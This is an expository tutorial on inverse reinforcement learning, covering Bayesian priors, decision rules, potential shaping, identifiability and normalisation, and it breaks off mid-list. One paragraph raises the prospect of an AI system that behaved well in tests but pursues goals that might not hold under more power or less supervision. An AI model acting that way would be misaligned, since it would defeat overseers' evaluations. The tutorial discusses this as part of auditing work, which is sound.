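# Inferring reward functions from behaviour: priors, identifiability and plausibility checks

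## Rewards, policies and Bayesian inference from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a driver, an animal, a shopper or a computer program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that scores how good each situation is, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the observer sees the behaviour and has to infer the reward function. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the observer must add assumptions. One is about how the agent chooses actions based on what it wants. Another is a prior, which gives each candidate reward function a probability before the observer sees any behaviour.

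### Environments, rewards and policies

Nearly all work on inferring reward functions uses a mathematical model of an agent acting over time, called a Markov decision process. Most of the model describes the environment, using a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$. The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a car. The states are the car's possible locations and orientations, the actions are the control signals, and the transition probabilities describe how the car responds. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

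The reward function $R$, the last part of the model, assigns a number to each state or to each pair of state and action. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attach rewards to states alone, because observers usually know little about the worth of individual actions and a richer function would overfit. Economists tend to use state and action together, as do Rawat and Rust (2026) in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work on the problem in economics and machine learning.

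A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. It completely describes the agent's behaviour, even in states the agent never visits.

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. A reward that arrives after $k$ steps is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 7.29 now. With $\gamma = 1$ there is no discounting, and the total reward can be infinite unless the process is sure to stop.

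The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same total for an agent that takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The optimal Q-value, $Q^*(s,a)$, assumes the best possible play after the first action, and it satisfies a recursive equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

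$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. In chess, for example, the usual reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, so nearly every move earns no immediate reward. The Q-values of those moves still differ widely, because some lead to a win and others to a loss. Behaviour depends on Q-values, so an observer who wants to infer the rewards has to work backwards through the whole chain of consequences.

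### The inverse problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). In the wording that Ramachandran and Amir reproduce, the problem is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of the environment. Two years later Russell and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterises the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and derives three algorithms for choosing among them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that Russell had already seen in 1998 that this set has more than one member. Economists had worked on much the same question since the 1980s under the name of dynamic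 discrete choice.

Recording an expert's policy, without inferring a reward function, may well be enough to imitate the expert in the situation where they were observed, but not when the situation changes. A policy lists what the agent does in one environment, while a reward function allows the observer to compute a new policy for another. Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data offer almost no direct evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the existing tax, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and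 reduce emissions.

The argument also applies to artificial agents. Suppose an AI system has behaved well through a long series of tests. Whether it will keep behaving well with more power or less supervision depends on what it pursues, which an auditor would like to infer from the test record. Steinhardt and Evans describe the more familiar role of IRL in AI safety, in which the machine is the observer and learns human values from human conduct. They stress that nobody ever observes the reward function itself, a difficulty that applies in both directions. A model that predicts actions very well can still have the reward wrong, and there is no known true reward to check it against.

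### Three decision rules

To infer a reward from a policy, the observer must assume a rule by which the agent gets from its reward to its policy. This is the decision rule, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats three such rules as standard. The literature also calls it a "behavioural model" or "planner", while Rawat and Rust use "decision rule" for the policy itself.

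Under optimal choice, the agent only ever takes actions with the highest Q-value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \quad \text{only if} \quad a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a')$$

When two actions tie, several policies satisfy this condition for the same reward function. The other two rules always give exactly one policy, as *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out. A bigger problem is that optimal choice fits real data poorly. Rawat and Rust observe that one action is almost always strictly best, so a perfect optimiser would choose the same action every time it reached the same state. People are less consistent, so an observer who took the rule literally would discard the true reward function after a single slip.

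Soft-optimal choice builds the variation into what the agent maximises. The agent collects its reward plus a bonus for keeping its behaviour random:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \Big(R(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\Big)\right]$$

$H$ is the entropy of the policy in a state, which is the average of $\log(1/p)$ over the agent's choices there, where $p$ is the probability of the action it picks. It is zero if the agent always does the same thing there and largest if all actions are equally likely. The weight $\alpha > 0$ sets the size of the bonus. The solution has a simple form:

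$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a')/\alpha\big)}$$

Here $Q_{\text{soft}}$ is the Q-value including future entropy bonuses. It solves Bellman's equation with the maximum replaced by the smoother quantity $\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp(Q_{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha)$. Only the ratio of reward to $\alpha$ affects the policy, so *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) measures rewards in units of $\alpha$ by setting $\alpha = 1$.

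Economists derive the same formula without assuming that anyone values randomness for its own sake. In their models, the agent optimises perfectly but also responds to circumstances that the observer can't see, such as a mood or a sudden errand. If these hidden influences follow the bell-like extreme value distribution, the agent's choices look random to the observer, with exactly these probabilities.

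Boltzmann choice takes its name from a formula in physics and uses the ordinary optimal Q-value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows its choices approach optimal. If one of two actions has a value 1 higher than the other, the agent takes it 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and more than 99% of the time when $\beta = 5$.

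The Boltzmann and soft-optimal formulas look similar, and for a single decision they agree (with $\beta = 1/\alpha$), but over several steps they can produce very different behaviour. A Boltzmann agent chooses using $Q^*$, which assumes that every later action will be optimal. A soft-optimal agent also counts the entropy bonus it will earn from later choices. Suppose one door leads to a prize of 1 and another leads to a landing with ten further doors, each hiding a prize of 0.5. With $\beta = 1$ and no discounting, the Boltzmann agent takes the first door, which is the better one, about 62% of the time. The soft-optimal agent with $\alpha = 1$ heads for the landing about 86% of the time, because ten options carry a large entropy bonus. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that, in general, entropy-maximising policies may take suboptimal actions with high probability.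 An observer who assumed the wrong one of these two rules would badly misjudge the prizes behind the doors.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference revises probabilities in light of evidence. Suppose an observer considers only two candidate reward functions. One makes the left-hand door worth 1 more than the right-hand door, and the other does the reverse. The observer finds them equally believable, so each has a prior probability of one half. The agent follows Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 1$ and goes left.

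The likelihood is the probability of that action under each candidate, which is 0.73 under the first and 0.27 under the second. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the posterior, here 0.73 for the first candidate. If the agent comes back and goes left again, the posterior for the first candidate rises to 0.88. The second candidate's probability never reaches zero, because an agent that makes mistakes could have gone left by mistake both times.

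Ramachandran and Amir applied this procedure to all reward functions at once. They assume that the agent is trying to maximise its reward (and isn't, say, exploring) and that its policy stays fixed over time, so that each observed pair of state and action counts as a separate piece of evidence. For observations $O = \{(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_k,a_k)\}$ their posterior is

$$P(R \mid O) = \frac{1}{Z'}\, \exp\left(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{k} Q^*(s_i,a_i,R)\right) P(R)$$

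where $P(R)$ is the prior, $Q^*(s_i,a_i,R)$ is the optimal Q-value if $R$ is the reward function, and $Z'$ makes the probabilities add up to one. (They write $\alpha$ for what is $\beta$ here.) Reward functions that make the observed actions look good gain probability.

The formula has a flaw. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, call the choice of likelihood ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the approach. One can see the trouble by adding 1 to the reward of every state. The agent behaves exactly as before, yet all the Q-values go up, and the exponential goes up with them. A reward function thus gains probability merely for being generous. The cause is the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, which differs from one reward function to the next, so that a constant $Z'$ cannot absorb it. Restoring it gives

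$$P(R \mid O) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s_i,a_i,R)\big)}{\sum_{a} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s_i,a,R)\big)}$$

and now the added 1 cancels out. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis work with this full softmax, and they put a prior on $\beta$ as well, so that the observer can learn how reliable the agent is along with what it wants.

That leaves the choice of $P(R)$. In the absence of other information, Ramachandran and Amir draw the reward of each state independently from one common distribution, and they offer several:

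- a uniform distribution between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, for an observer who is "completely agnostic", or a flat prior over all real numbers for one who doesn't want to name a maximum (such a prior is "improper", as its total probability is infinite);
- a Gaussian or Laplacian distribution, both peaked at zero, for problems where most states matter little;
- a Beta distribution with its mass at the two ends, for planning problems in which a few goal states carry high reward and the rest little or none.

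They also tried a prior that doesn't treat the rewards of different states as independent. In simulated adventure games, where an agent looks for treasure in a dungeon, neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards, because once the agent is picking up the treasure, it hardly matters whether some door is locked. An Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets, links the rewards of neighbouring states, and it recovered the true rewards significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors did. The test favoured the Ising prior, since the experimenters built the games and knew what structure to expect, but it still shows that the choice of prior can change the rewards inferred from the same data.

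A method for inferring rewards can assume a prior even when its formula doesn't include one. Ng and Russell's algorithm returns a single reward function and doesn't use probabilities over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, when the observer knows the whole policy and the policy is optimal, this algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. Its users were therefore assuming, knowingly or not, that most rewards are close to zero.

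### The three-room example

A very small environment is enough to work through these ideas by hand. An agent starts at a point where it can go Left or Right. Left leads to room L. Right leads to a hallway with two doors, and the agent must go through one of them, into room A or room B. The episode ends when the agent enters any of the three rooms. Every move always succeeds.

Only the final room carries reward, so three numbers, $r_L$, $r_A$ and $r_B$, make up the whole reward function. There is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), and the longer walk to A or B therefore costs the agent nothing. The optimal Q-values follow at once:

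$$Q^*(\text{start},\text{Left}) = r_L, \qquad Q^*(\text{start},\text{Right}) = \max(r_A, r_B)$$

In the hallway, the Q-value of each door is the reward of the room behind it. A policy must specify a choice at the start and another in the hallway, but an agent that always goes Left never reveals which door it would have taken.

Under the prior, the rewards for the three rooms are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. This is Ramachandran and Amir's agnostic prior with $R_{\max} = 1$, except that the starting point and the hallway have a fixed reward of zero. Each reward function is a point in a cube with sides of length 2, and the prior probability of any set of reward functions is its volume divided by 8.

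What could an observer determine about $r_L$, $r_A$ and $r_B$ by watching this agent for as long as they liked? And before the agent takes its first step, what does the prior imply about where it will go?

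## Reward functions that behaviour cannot tell apart

Suppose the agent in the three-room example always goes Left. A perfect optimiser does this only if room L is at least as good as the better of the other two, so the observer learns that $r_L \ge \max(r_A, r_B)$. Watching the agent go Left another thousand times adds no information. If the observer also knew that the agent would choose room A over room B from the hallway, they would still learn only that $r_L \ge r_A \ge r_B$. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for rooms L, A and B fit this behaviour, as do rewards of 0.3, 0.29 and −0.9, or zero for every room.

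### The feasible set

For a given environment and decision rule, the feasible set of a policy is the set of all reward functions that produce the policy. If the rule is optimal choice, the set contains all reward functions that allow the policy, since ties leave the agent free to do several things. The reward function is identifiable if the feasible set has exactly one member, and partially identifiable if the set has several members but excludes some reward functions.

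The observer may still be able to answer particular questions. If every reward function in the feasible set ranks room A above room B, then the observer knows that the agent prefers A, even without knowing which of those functions is the agent's.

An observer who has seen only ten actions has a poor estimate of the policy, and more observations will improve it, but they cannot distinguish reward functions that produce the same policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that for a soft-optimal agent whose reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. However, they measure the error on a scale that follows the curvature of the fit. If changing the weights in some direction does not affect how well the reward function fits the data,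 an error in that direction does not count on this scale and may never shrink.

To keep the two problems apart, assume from here on that the observer knows the policy exactly, in every state, and knows the environment and the decision rule too. (An unknown decision rule makes matters worse.)

### Optimal choice and potential shaping

If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so the all-zero reward function belongs to every feasible set. Ng and Russell pointed this out in 2000.

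A less trivial ambiguity comes from work on training agents, where programmers often add bonuses for progress to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, recount the case of a simulated bicycle that earned a bonus for riding towards its goal and lost nothing for riding away. It learned to ride in circles. They asked which bonuses a programmer can add without changing the best policy, and their answer was potential shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and change the reward to

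$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s') \mid s,a\big]$$

(They write it with the opposite sign, which makes no difference, as $\Phi$ can be anything.) The agent receives $\Phi(s)$ for being in state $s$, but it has already paid for this one step earlier, at the discounted price. Over a whole trajectory the expected extra reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s_0) - \gamma\Phi(s_1) + \gamma\Phi(s_1) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \dots\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s_0)\big]$$

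Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Every policy's total reward therefore changes by the same amount, so the same policy remains optimal.

The whole feasible set of an optimal policy has a simple description. Choose any function $v$ of the state, and any set of gaps $g(s,a)$ that are zero for the actions the agent takes and zero or more for all others. Then

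$$r(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[v(s') \mid s,a\big] - g(s,a)$$

makes the policy optimal, and every feasible reward function has this form. To check it, put $Q^*(s,a) = v(s) - g(s,a)$ into Bellman's equation. The largest Q-value in each state is $v(s)$, and the two sides match. So $v$ is the value of each state to the agent, and $g$ is how much worse each rejected action would have been. A perfect optimiser reveals neither. It never shows how much it would have minded doing something else.

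### The feasible set of a soft-optimal agent

An agent that sometimes takes the worse action reveals more about its reward function than one that always takes the best, because how often it does so shows how much the actions differ in value. If we measure rewards in units of $\alpha$, so that $\alpha = 1$, we can derive the feasible set for a soft-optimal agent in three steps.

Start from the policy formula. Write $V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)$ for the soft value of a state. The probability of an action is then $\exp(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V(s))$, and taking logarithms gives

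$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s)$$

Next, Bellman's equation for this agent is $Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]$. Substituting the first equation into it and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big]$$

The observer knows $\log \pi$, the transitions and $\gamma$, but not $V$. One might hope that only some functions $V$ are possible. So, as the last step, pick any bounded function $v$ of the state, put it in place of $V$, and let the formula define a reward function. Try $Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$ as the solution of its Bellman equation. The soft value that goes with this $Q$ is

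$$\log \sum_a \exp\big(\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)\big) = v(s) + \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = v(s)$$

because the action probabilities add up to one. The equation holds, its solution is unique when $\gamma < 1$, and the policy it produces is $\pi$. Every $v$ therefore gives a feasible reward function, and there are no others. Any two of them differ by potential shaping.

The simplest reward function in this set has $v = 0$, which leaves $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The reward for an action then depends only on how likely the agent is to take it, and every state has the same value. This reward function fits the behaviour perfectly but is useless as an account of the agent's psychology.

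With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the reward function has $S \times A$ entries. The policy supplies only $S \times (A-1)$ independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves $S$ numbers undetermined, which are the values of $v$ in each state. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the same formula for an agent that acts for $T$ steps with a different reward function at each step, which leaves $T \times S$ numbers undetermined.

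The Boltzmann rule leaves the reward function equally ambiguous. If $\beta$ is known, the policy determines the gap in value between the best action and each of the others, which fixes $g$ in the earlier formula but leaves $v$ free.

Economists studied this problem first. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that, in dynamic discrete choice, two reward functions give the same choice probabilities if and only if they differ by a potential. Kang also lists Rust (1994) among the earlier treatments of the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved the corresponding result for entropy-regularised agents in 2021. That year, Kim and colleagues studied which deterministic environments allow an observer to recover rewards, in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

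### A cat in two states

A cat is either in the kitchen or in the garden. In each state it can stay or use the cat flap, which takes it to the other state. It stays 80% of the time in the kitchen and 50% in the garden. It is soft-optimal with $\gamma = 0.9$. The formula gives the rewards below for two choices of $v$, one that is zero in both states and one that is 10 in the kitchen and 0 in the garden.

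| State and action | Reward if $v = (0, 0)$ | Reward if $v = (10, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, stay | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| Kitchen, use flap | −1.61 | 8.39 |
| Garden, stay | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Garden, use flap | −0.69 | −9.69 |

The second column produces the same behaviour as the first, even though its rewards look very different, with 8.39 for going out and −9.69 for coming back in. In the kitchen, staying has a Q-value of $0.78 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.78$, and leaving has a Q-value of $8.39 + 0.9 \times 0 = 8.39$. The difference is 1.39, the logarithm of 4, so the cat stays four times as often as it leaves. In the first column, the continuation values are all zero, so the rewards themselves differ by 1.39.

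If the flap is locked from the inside, a cat in the kitchen can push at it but stays where it is. Both actions then lead to the same future, so only the immediate rewards matter. The first cat still pushes the flap one time in five. The second cat pushes it more than 99.9% of the time, since each push gives a reward of 8.39 and no longer takes the cat out of the kitchen. An observer who had watched only while the flap worked could not have known which behaviour to expect, however long they had watched.

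After some changes, though, the reward functions still make the same predictions. Suppose the owner boards up the inside of the flap, so that the cat can no longer use it from the kitchen. A cat in the garden can still come in, but would then have to stay in. Both reward functions predict that it now comes in 40% of the time instead of 50%. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that, in general, the shaping terms still cancel when options are removed, so every feasible reward function makes the same prediction, and the observer can use $\log \pi$ as if it were the true reward. The same is true for the difference in value between any two policies. Neither result generally holds if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, because the cancellation depends on both.

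The locked flap causes trouble because the rewards in the second column depend on the old transitions. The reward of 8.39 for using the flap includes a bonus for being out of the kitchen at the next step, and the cat still gets this bonus when the flap is locked and it stays in the kitchen. If the reward also depended on the next state, it could instead deduct an amount only when the cat ends up in the kitchen. Shaping of that kind is harmless under any transitions. But it doesn't help the observer, who never saw a cat use the flap and remain in the kitchen, and so has no evidence about the reward for doing so.

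### Which data leave which ambiguity

Behaviour is only one source of evidence about rewards. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues compare sources by which reward functions each cannot distinguish, even with unlimited data. One source is at least as informative as another if it distinguishes every pair of reward functions that the other does. A source is good enough for a purpose if all the reward functions it cannot rule out lead to the same result for that purpose.

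For rewards that depend on state and action, the main sources form an order, from the most informative to the least:

| What the observer knows perfectly | What remains open |
|---|---|
| The optimal Q-value of every action | Nothing |
| How often the agent would choose one whole trajectory over another, with known noise | Shaping whose potential is the same in every starting state |
| A Boltzmann or soft-optimal policy | Any shaping |
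| An optimal policy | Any shaping, and the size of every gap between the best action and the rest |

The first row follows from Bellman's equation, which determines the reward from the Q-values. In the second row, the choices reveal the difference in total reward between trajectories. Shaping changes each total only by the potential of the starting state, so the difference stays the same if all starting states have the same potential. If the reward may also depend on the next state, policies leave a further ambiguity, because an agent that maximises expected reward treats a guaranteed reward of 1 exactly like an even chance of 0 or 2, and its policy is the same in both cases.

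How much the ambiguity matters depends on the observer's purpose. Someone who wants to reproduce a soft-optimal agent's behaviour in the same environment can use any reward function from the third row. The fourth row is riskier even for this, since it includes the zero reward. But if the observer also knows that the actions the agent avoids are strictly worse, the zero reward is ruled out, and every remaining reward function produces the observed policy. Knowing only that the reward function is in the third row is not enough to predict behaviour under new transitions. Skalse's thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, makes a similar distinction between purposes. An engineer who uses IRL for imitation needn't care whether the inferred preferences are the real ones, as long as they help, but someone who wants to understand an agent's motives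 does need to care.

### Normalisation

Economists usually resolve this ambiguity by assuming that part of the reward function is known. They pick one action in every state, called the anchor action, and set its reward to zero.

Kang shows why this is enough. With the reward of the anchor action $a_s$ equal to zero, the soft-optimal formula becomes

$$V(s) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a_s\big] - \log \pi(a_s \mid s)$$

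This gives one linear equation and one unknown per state, and the system has exactly one solution. Once the observer knows $V$, they can calculate all the other rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* generalises this approach, so that it is enough to fix the average reward in each state under any reference policy, for example by making the rewards in each state sum to zero.

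If staying is the anchor, the cat's reward is −5.62 for going out and 4.23 for coming in. If using the flap is the anchor, its reward is 0.95 for staying in the kitchen and 0.43 for staying in the garden. The two reward functions differ in which place has the higher value for the cat. They also give different predictions for the locked flap, which the cat would push 0.4% of the time under the first and 28% of the time under the second.

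Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it is compatible with any behaviour. For the same reason, behaviour cannot provide evidence for it. The anchor is harmless when the analyst only wants to describe the agent, or to ask questions that have the same answer under every feasible reward function. The answers to other questions depend on a convention, unless there is outside evidence for the anchor. For example, doing nothing may really bring no immediate reward. In some studies, auxiliary data record the actual rewards for some actions, and the analyst can use these in place of the zero.

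### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another way to shrink the feasible set is to assume that the agent's reward depends only on its state, not on its action. This greatly limits shaping, because the added term $\Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a]$ must then be the same for every action in a state. According to a theorem that Kang states, the observer can recover a state-only reward up to an added constant if and only if the transitions allow only constant potentials to meet this condition.

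The cat's environment passes the test, because the cat can reach either place from the kitchen, which means the two must have the same potential. But the cat's behaviour contradicts the assumption. If only location mattered, a cat that stays in the kitchen 80% of the time would also come in from the garden 80% of the time, but this one comes in 50% of the time. If it had come in 80% of the time, the observer could have concluded that the kitchen is worth 1.54 more per step than the garden. Unlike an anchor, a state-only reward is therefore a claim about the agent that the data can contradict. Behaviour that fits the claim doesn't prove it, since shaped reward functions that depend on actions would fit equally well.

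The three-room example shows how much an inference can depend on a seemingly harmless assumption. Suppose the agent is soft-optimal, goes Left half the time and, in the hallway, picks room A three times out of four. Then $r_A$ exceeds $r_B$ by $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, and $r_L$ exceeds $r_B$ by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The observer has recovered all three rewards up to a shared constant, which no behaviour could reveal because the agent always ends up in exactly one room.

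This inference assumes that the hallway has no reward. Without that assumption, the same behaviour would also fit rewards that are 5 higher for A and B and 5 lower for the hallway. One could still compare the rewards of A and B, but not either of them with the reward of L.

Fu, Luo and Levine's general condition for deterministic environments explains this. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state. If these links connect all the states, adding a non-constant potential's shaping term to a state-only reward makes it depend on more than the current state. In the three-room example, L is linked to the hallway and A is linked to B, but no link joins the two pairs, so the condition fails.

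Fu and colleagues designed adversarial IRL around this idea. The method trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from an imitator's, and splits the classifier's score into a reward and a potential. Kang finds that the split recovers the true reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, the environment is deterministic, the links connect all the states and training reaches exact equilibrium. Without these conditions the method learns at best $\log \pi$, which the observer could have estimated by counting actions.

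### Several environments or discount factors

An observer who doesn't want to make assumptions about the form of the reward can look for more varied behaviour. Cao and colleagues show that watching the same agent under different transitions or a different discount factor can remove most of the ambiguity. Each set of conditions gives its own formula for the reward, and if the reward is the same in both, the formulas must agree:

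$$\log \pi_1(a \mid s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \mathbb{E}_1\big[v_1(s')\big] = \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2 \mathbb{E}_2\big[v_2(s')\big]$$

There are $S \times A$ of these equations and only $2S$ unknowns, but the equations can never determine a constant added to all rewards, because it does not affect behaviour in any environment that never ends. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) gives a condition on the rank of a matrix for testing whether this constant is the only remaining ambiguity when several experts share a reward function. The condition is not met if two experts' environments are too similar.

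The locked flap is a suitable second environment for the cat. The log-odds that it pushes are $-1.39 + 0.9\,(v_{\text{kitchen}} - v_{\text{garden}})$, where $v$ is the value of a place in the original environment, so the rate of pushing gives the difference between these two values. A cat that pushes one time in five values the two places equally. Only the constant added to both values is then unknown. The observer can now predict the cat's choices in the garden while the flap is locked, so those choices test the whole model.

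This method adds evidence about the agent and doesn't rely on a convention. It assumes that the agent wants the same things in both environments, or that the experts share one reward function. It also assumes that the agent knows the environment has changed. A cat that hasn't noticed the lock will keep pushing the flap at the old rate, and an observer who overlooks this will wrongly conclude that the cat values the two places equally.

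### Simplicity

Another option is to choose the simplest reward function in the feasible set. Shehab and colleagues do this for rewards that vary over time, where the ambiguity is worst. They look for either the reward function that changes least often or the one that needs the fewest underlying features (a low-rank matrix). For the first task, they give an algorithm that finds an exact solution in a reasonable time. It works backwards from the final step, extending each period of constant reward until no constant reward is consistent with the policy, and then starts a new period.

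If the algorithm returns a reward function with two changes, then no feasible reward function has fewer, so the observer has learned that the agent's reward changed at least twice. The conclusion that it changed exactly twice relies on Occam's razor, and the reward may well have changed more often.

Shehab and colleagues say there is no general consensus on how to choose from the feasible set. Some older methods pick the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the next-best alternative by the widest margin, while adversarial IRL favours a state-only reward, which is meant to carry over to other environments. Each choice relies on a judgement, made before seeing any behaviour, about which reward functions are more credible or at least more useful, and a Bayesian would put that judgement into the prior.

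### Games

When several agents interact, each is part of the others' environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. In its main example, rangers patrol a wildlife reserve and poachers react to the patrols. The follower is soft-optimal, so an observer can infer from its choices, up to a constant, the reward of each of its actions averaged over the leader's actions.

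Suppose the rangers spend half their time in the north of the reserve. One poacher who goes north gets 4 if the rangers are away and −2 if they are there, an average of 1. Another gets 1.5 if they are away and 0.5 if they are there, which also averages 1. As long as the patrols stay the same, the two poachers behave identically. If the rangers moved to the north permanently, the first poacher would avoid it, but the second would still get 0.5 from going there.

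If the follower's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, a single leader policy can reveal the weights only if the follower has at least $d+1$ actions and the features vary enough between those actions. Bergerault and colleagues seek only a reward estimate good enough for the leader to plan with, rather than the exact weights. But they prove that in some games a leader who sticks to one policy cannot get even this, whichever policy it is and however long the leader observes the follower.

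Their solution is for the leader to experiment by repeatedly choosing a new policy that should draw an informative response, in effect creating new environments. After $K$ rounds, the reward the leader loses by planning with its estimate is roughly proportional to $d/\sqrt{K}$, and they prove that no method can make the loss shrink faster with $K$, apart from logarithmic factors.

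## When the agent's decision rule is also unknown

An agent in the three-room example always goes Right and enters room A. A perfect optimiser would do this if room A had the highest reward. A perverse agent, which always picks the worst option, would do it if room A had the lowest reward. A machine with the fixed program "go Right, then take door A" would do it whatever the rewards were.

An observer who knows the decision rule can dismiss two of these explanations immediately, but nobody knows the rule that people follow. Skalse's thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

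### Splitting a policy into a rule and a reward

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows the agent's policy and environment perfectly but knows nothing about its decision rule. The rule can be any function $p$ that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A decomposition of the policy $\pi$ is a pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R) = \pi$. The agent that enters room A has at least these:

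| Decision rule | Rewards of rooms L, A and B |
|---|---|
| Seek the highest total reward | 0, 1, 0 |
| Seek the lowest total reward | 0, −1, 0 |
| Go Right and take door A, whatever the rewards | Any |

The no-free-lunch result holds because any reward function can be paired with a decision rule that returns the agent's policy $\pi$ for every input. Each such pair is a decomposition of $\pi$, so the behaviour doesn't exclude any reward function. Watching the agent in new environments can remove most of the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, but it may not help here, because a rule that ignores rewards can prescribe actions for every environment.

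This matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best achievable total reward. Whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function. Suppose a robot must carry the agent to one of the three rooms, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when the robot picks a room worth −1 and another is worth 1. If the robot picks a room at random, its expected regret can be as high as 4/3.

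### Occam's razor

The result is unsurprising, since it treats every conceivable rule as a live possibility. The obvious remedy is a prior that favours simple explanations. The standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object, and a simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that even this prior fails. Their argument has four steps:

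1. No decomposition is much simpler than the policy itself. A program that outputs $(p, R)$ becomes a program for $\pi$ once someone adds an instruction to apply $p$ to $R$.
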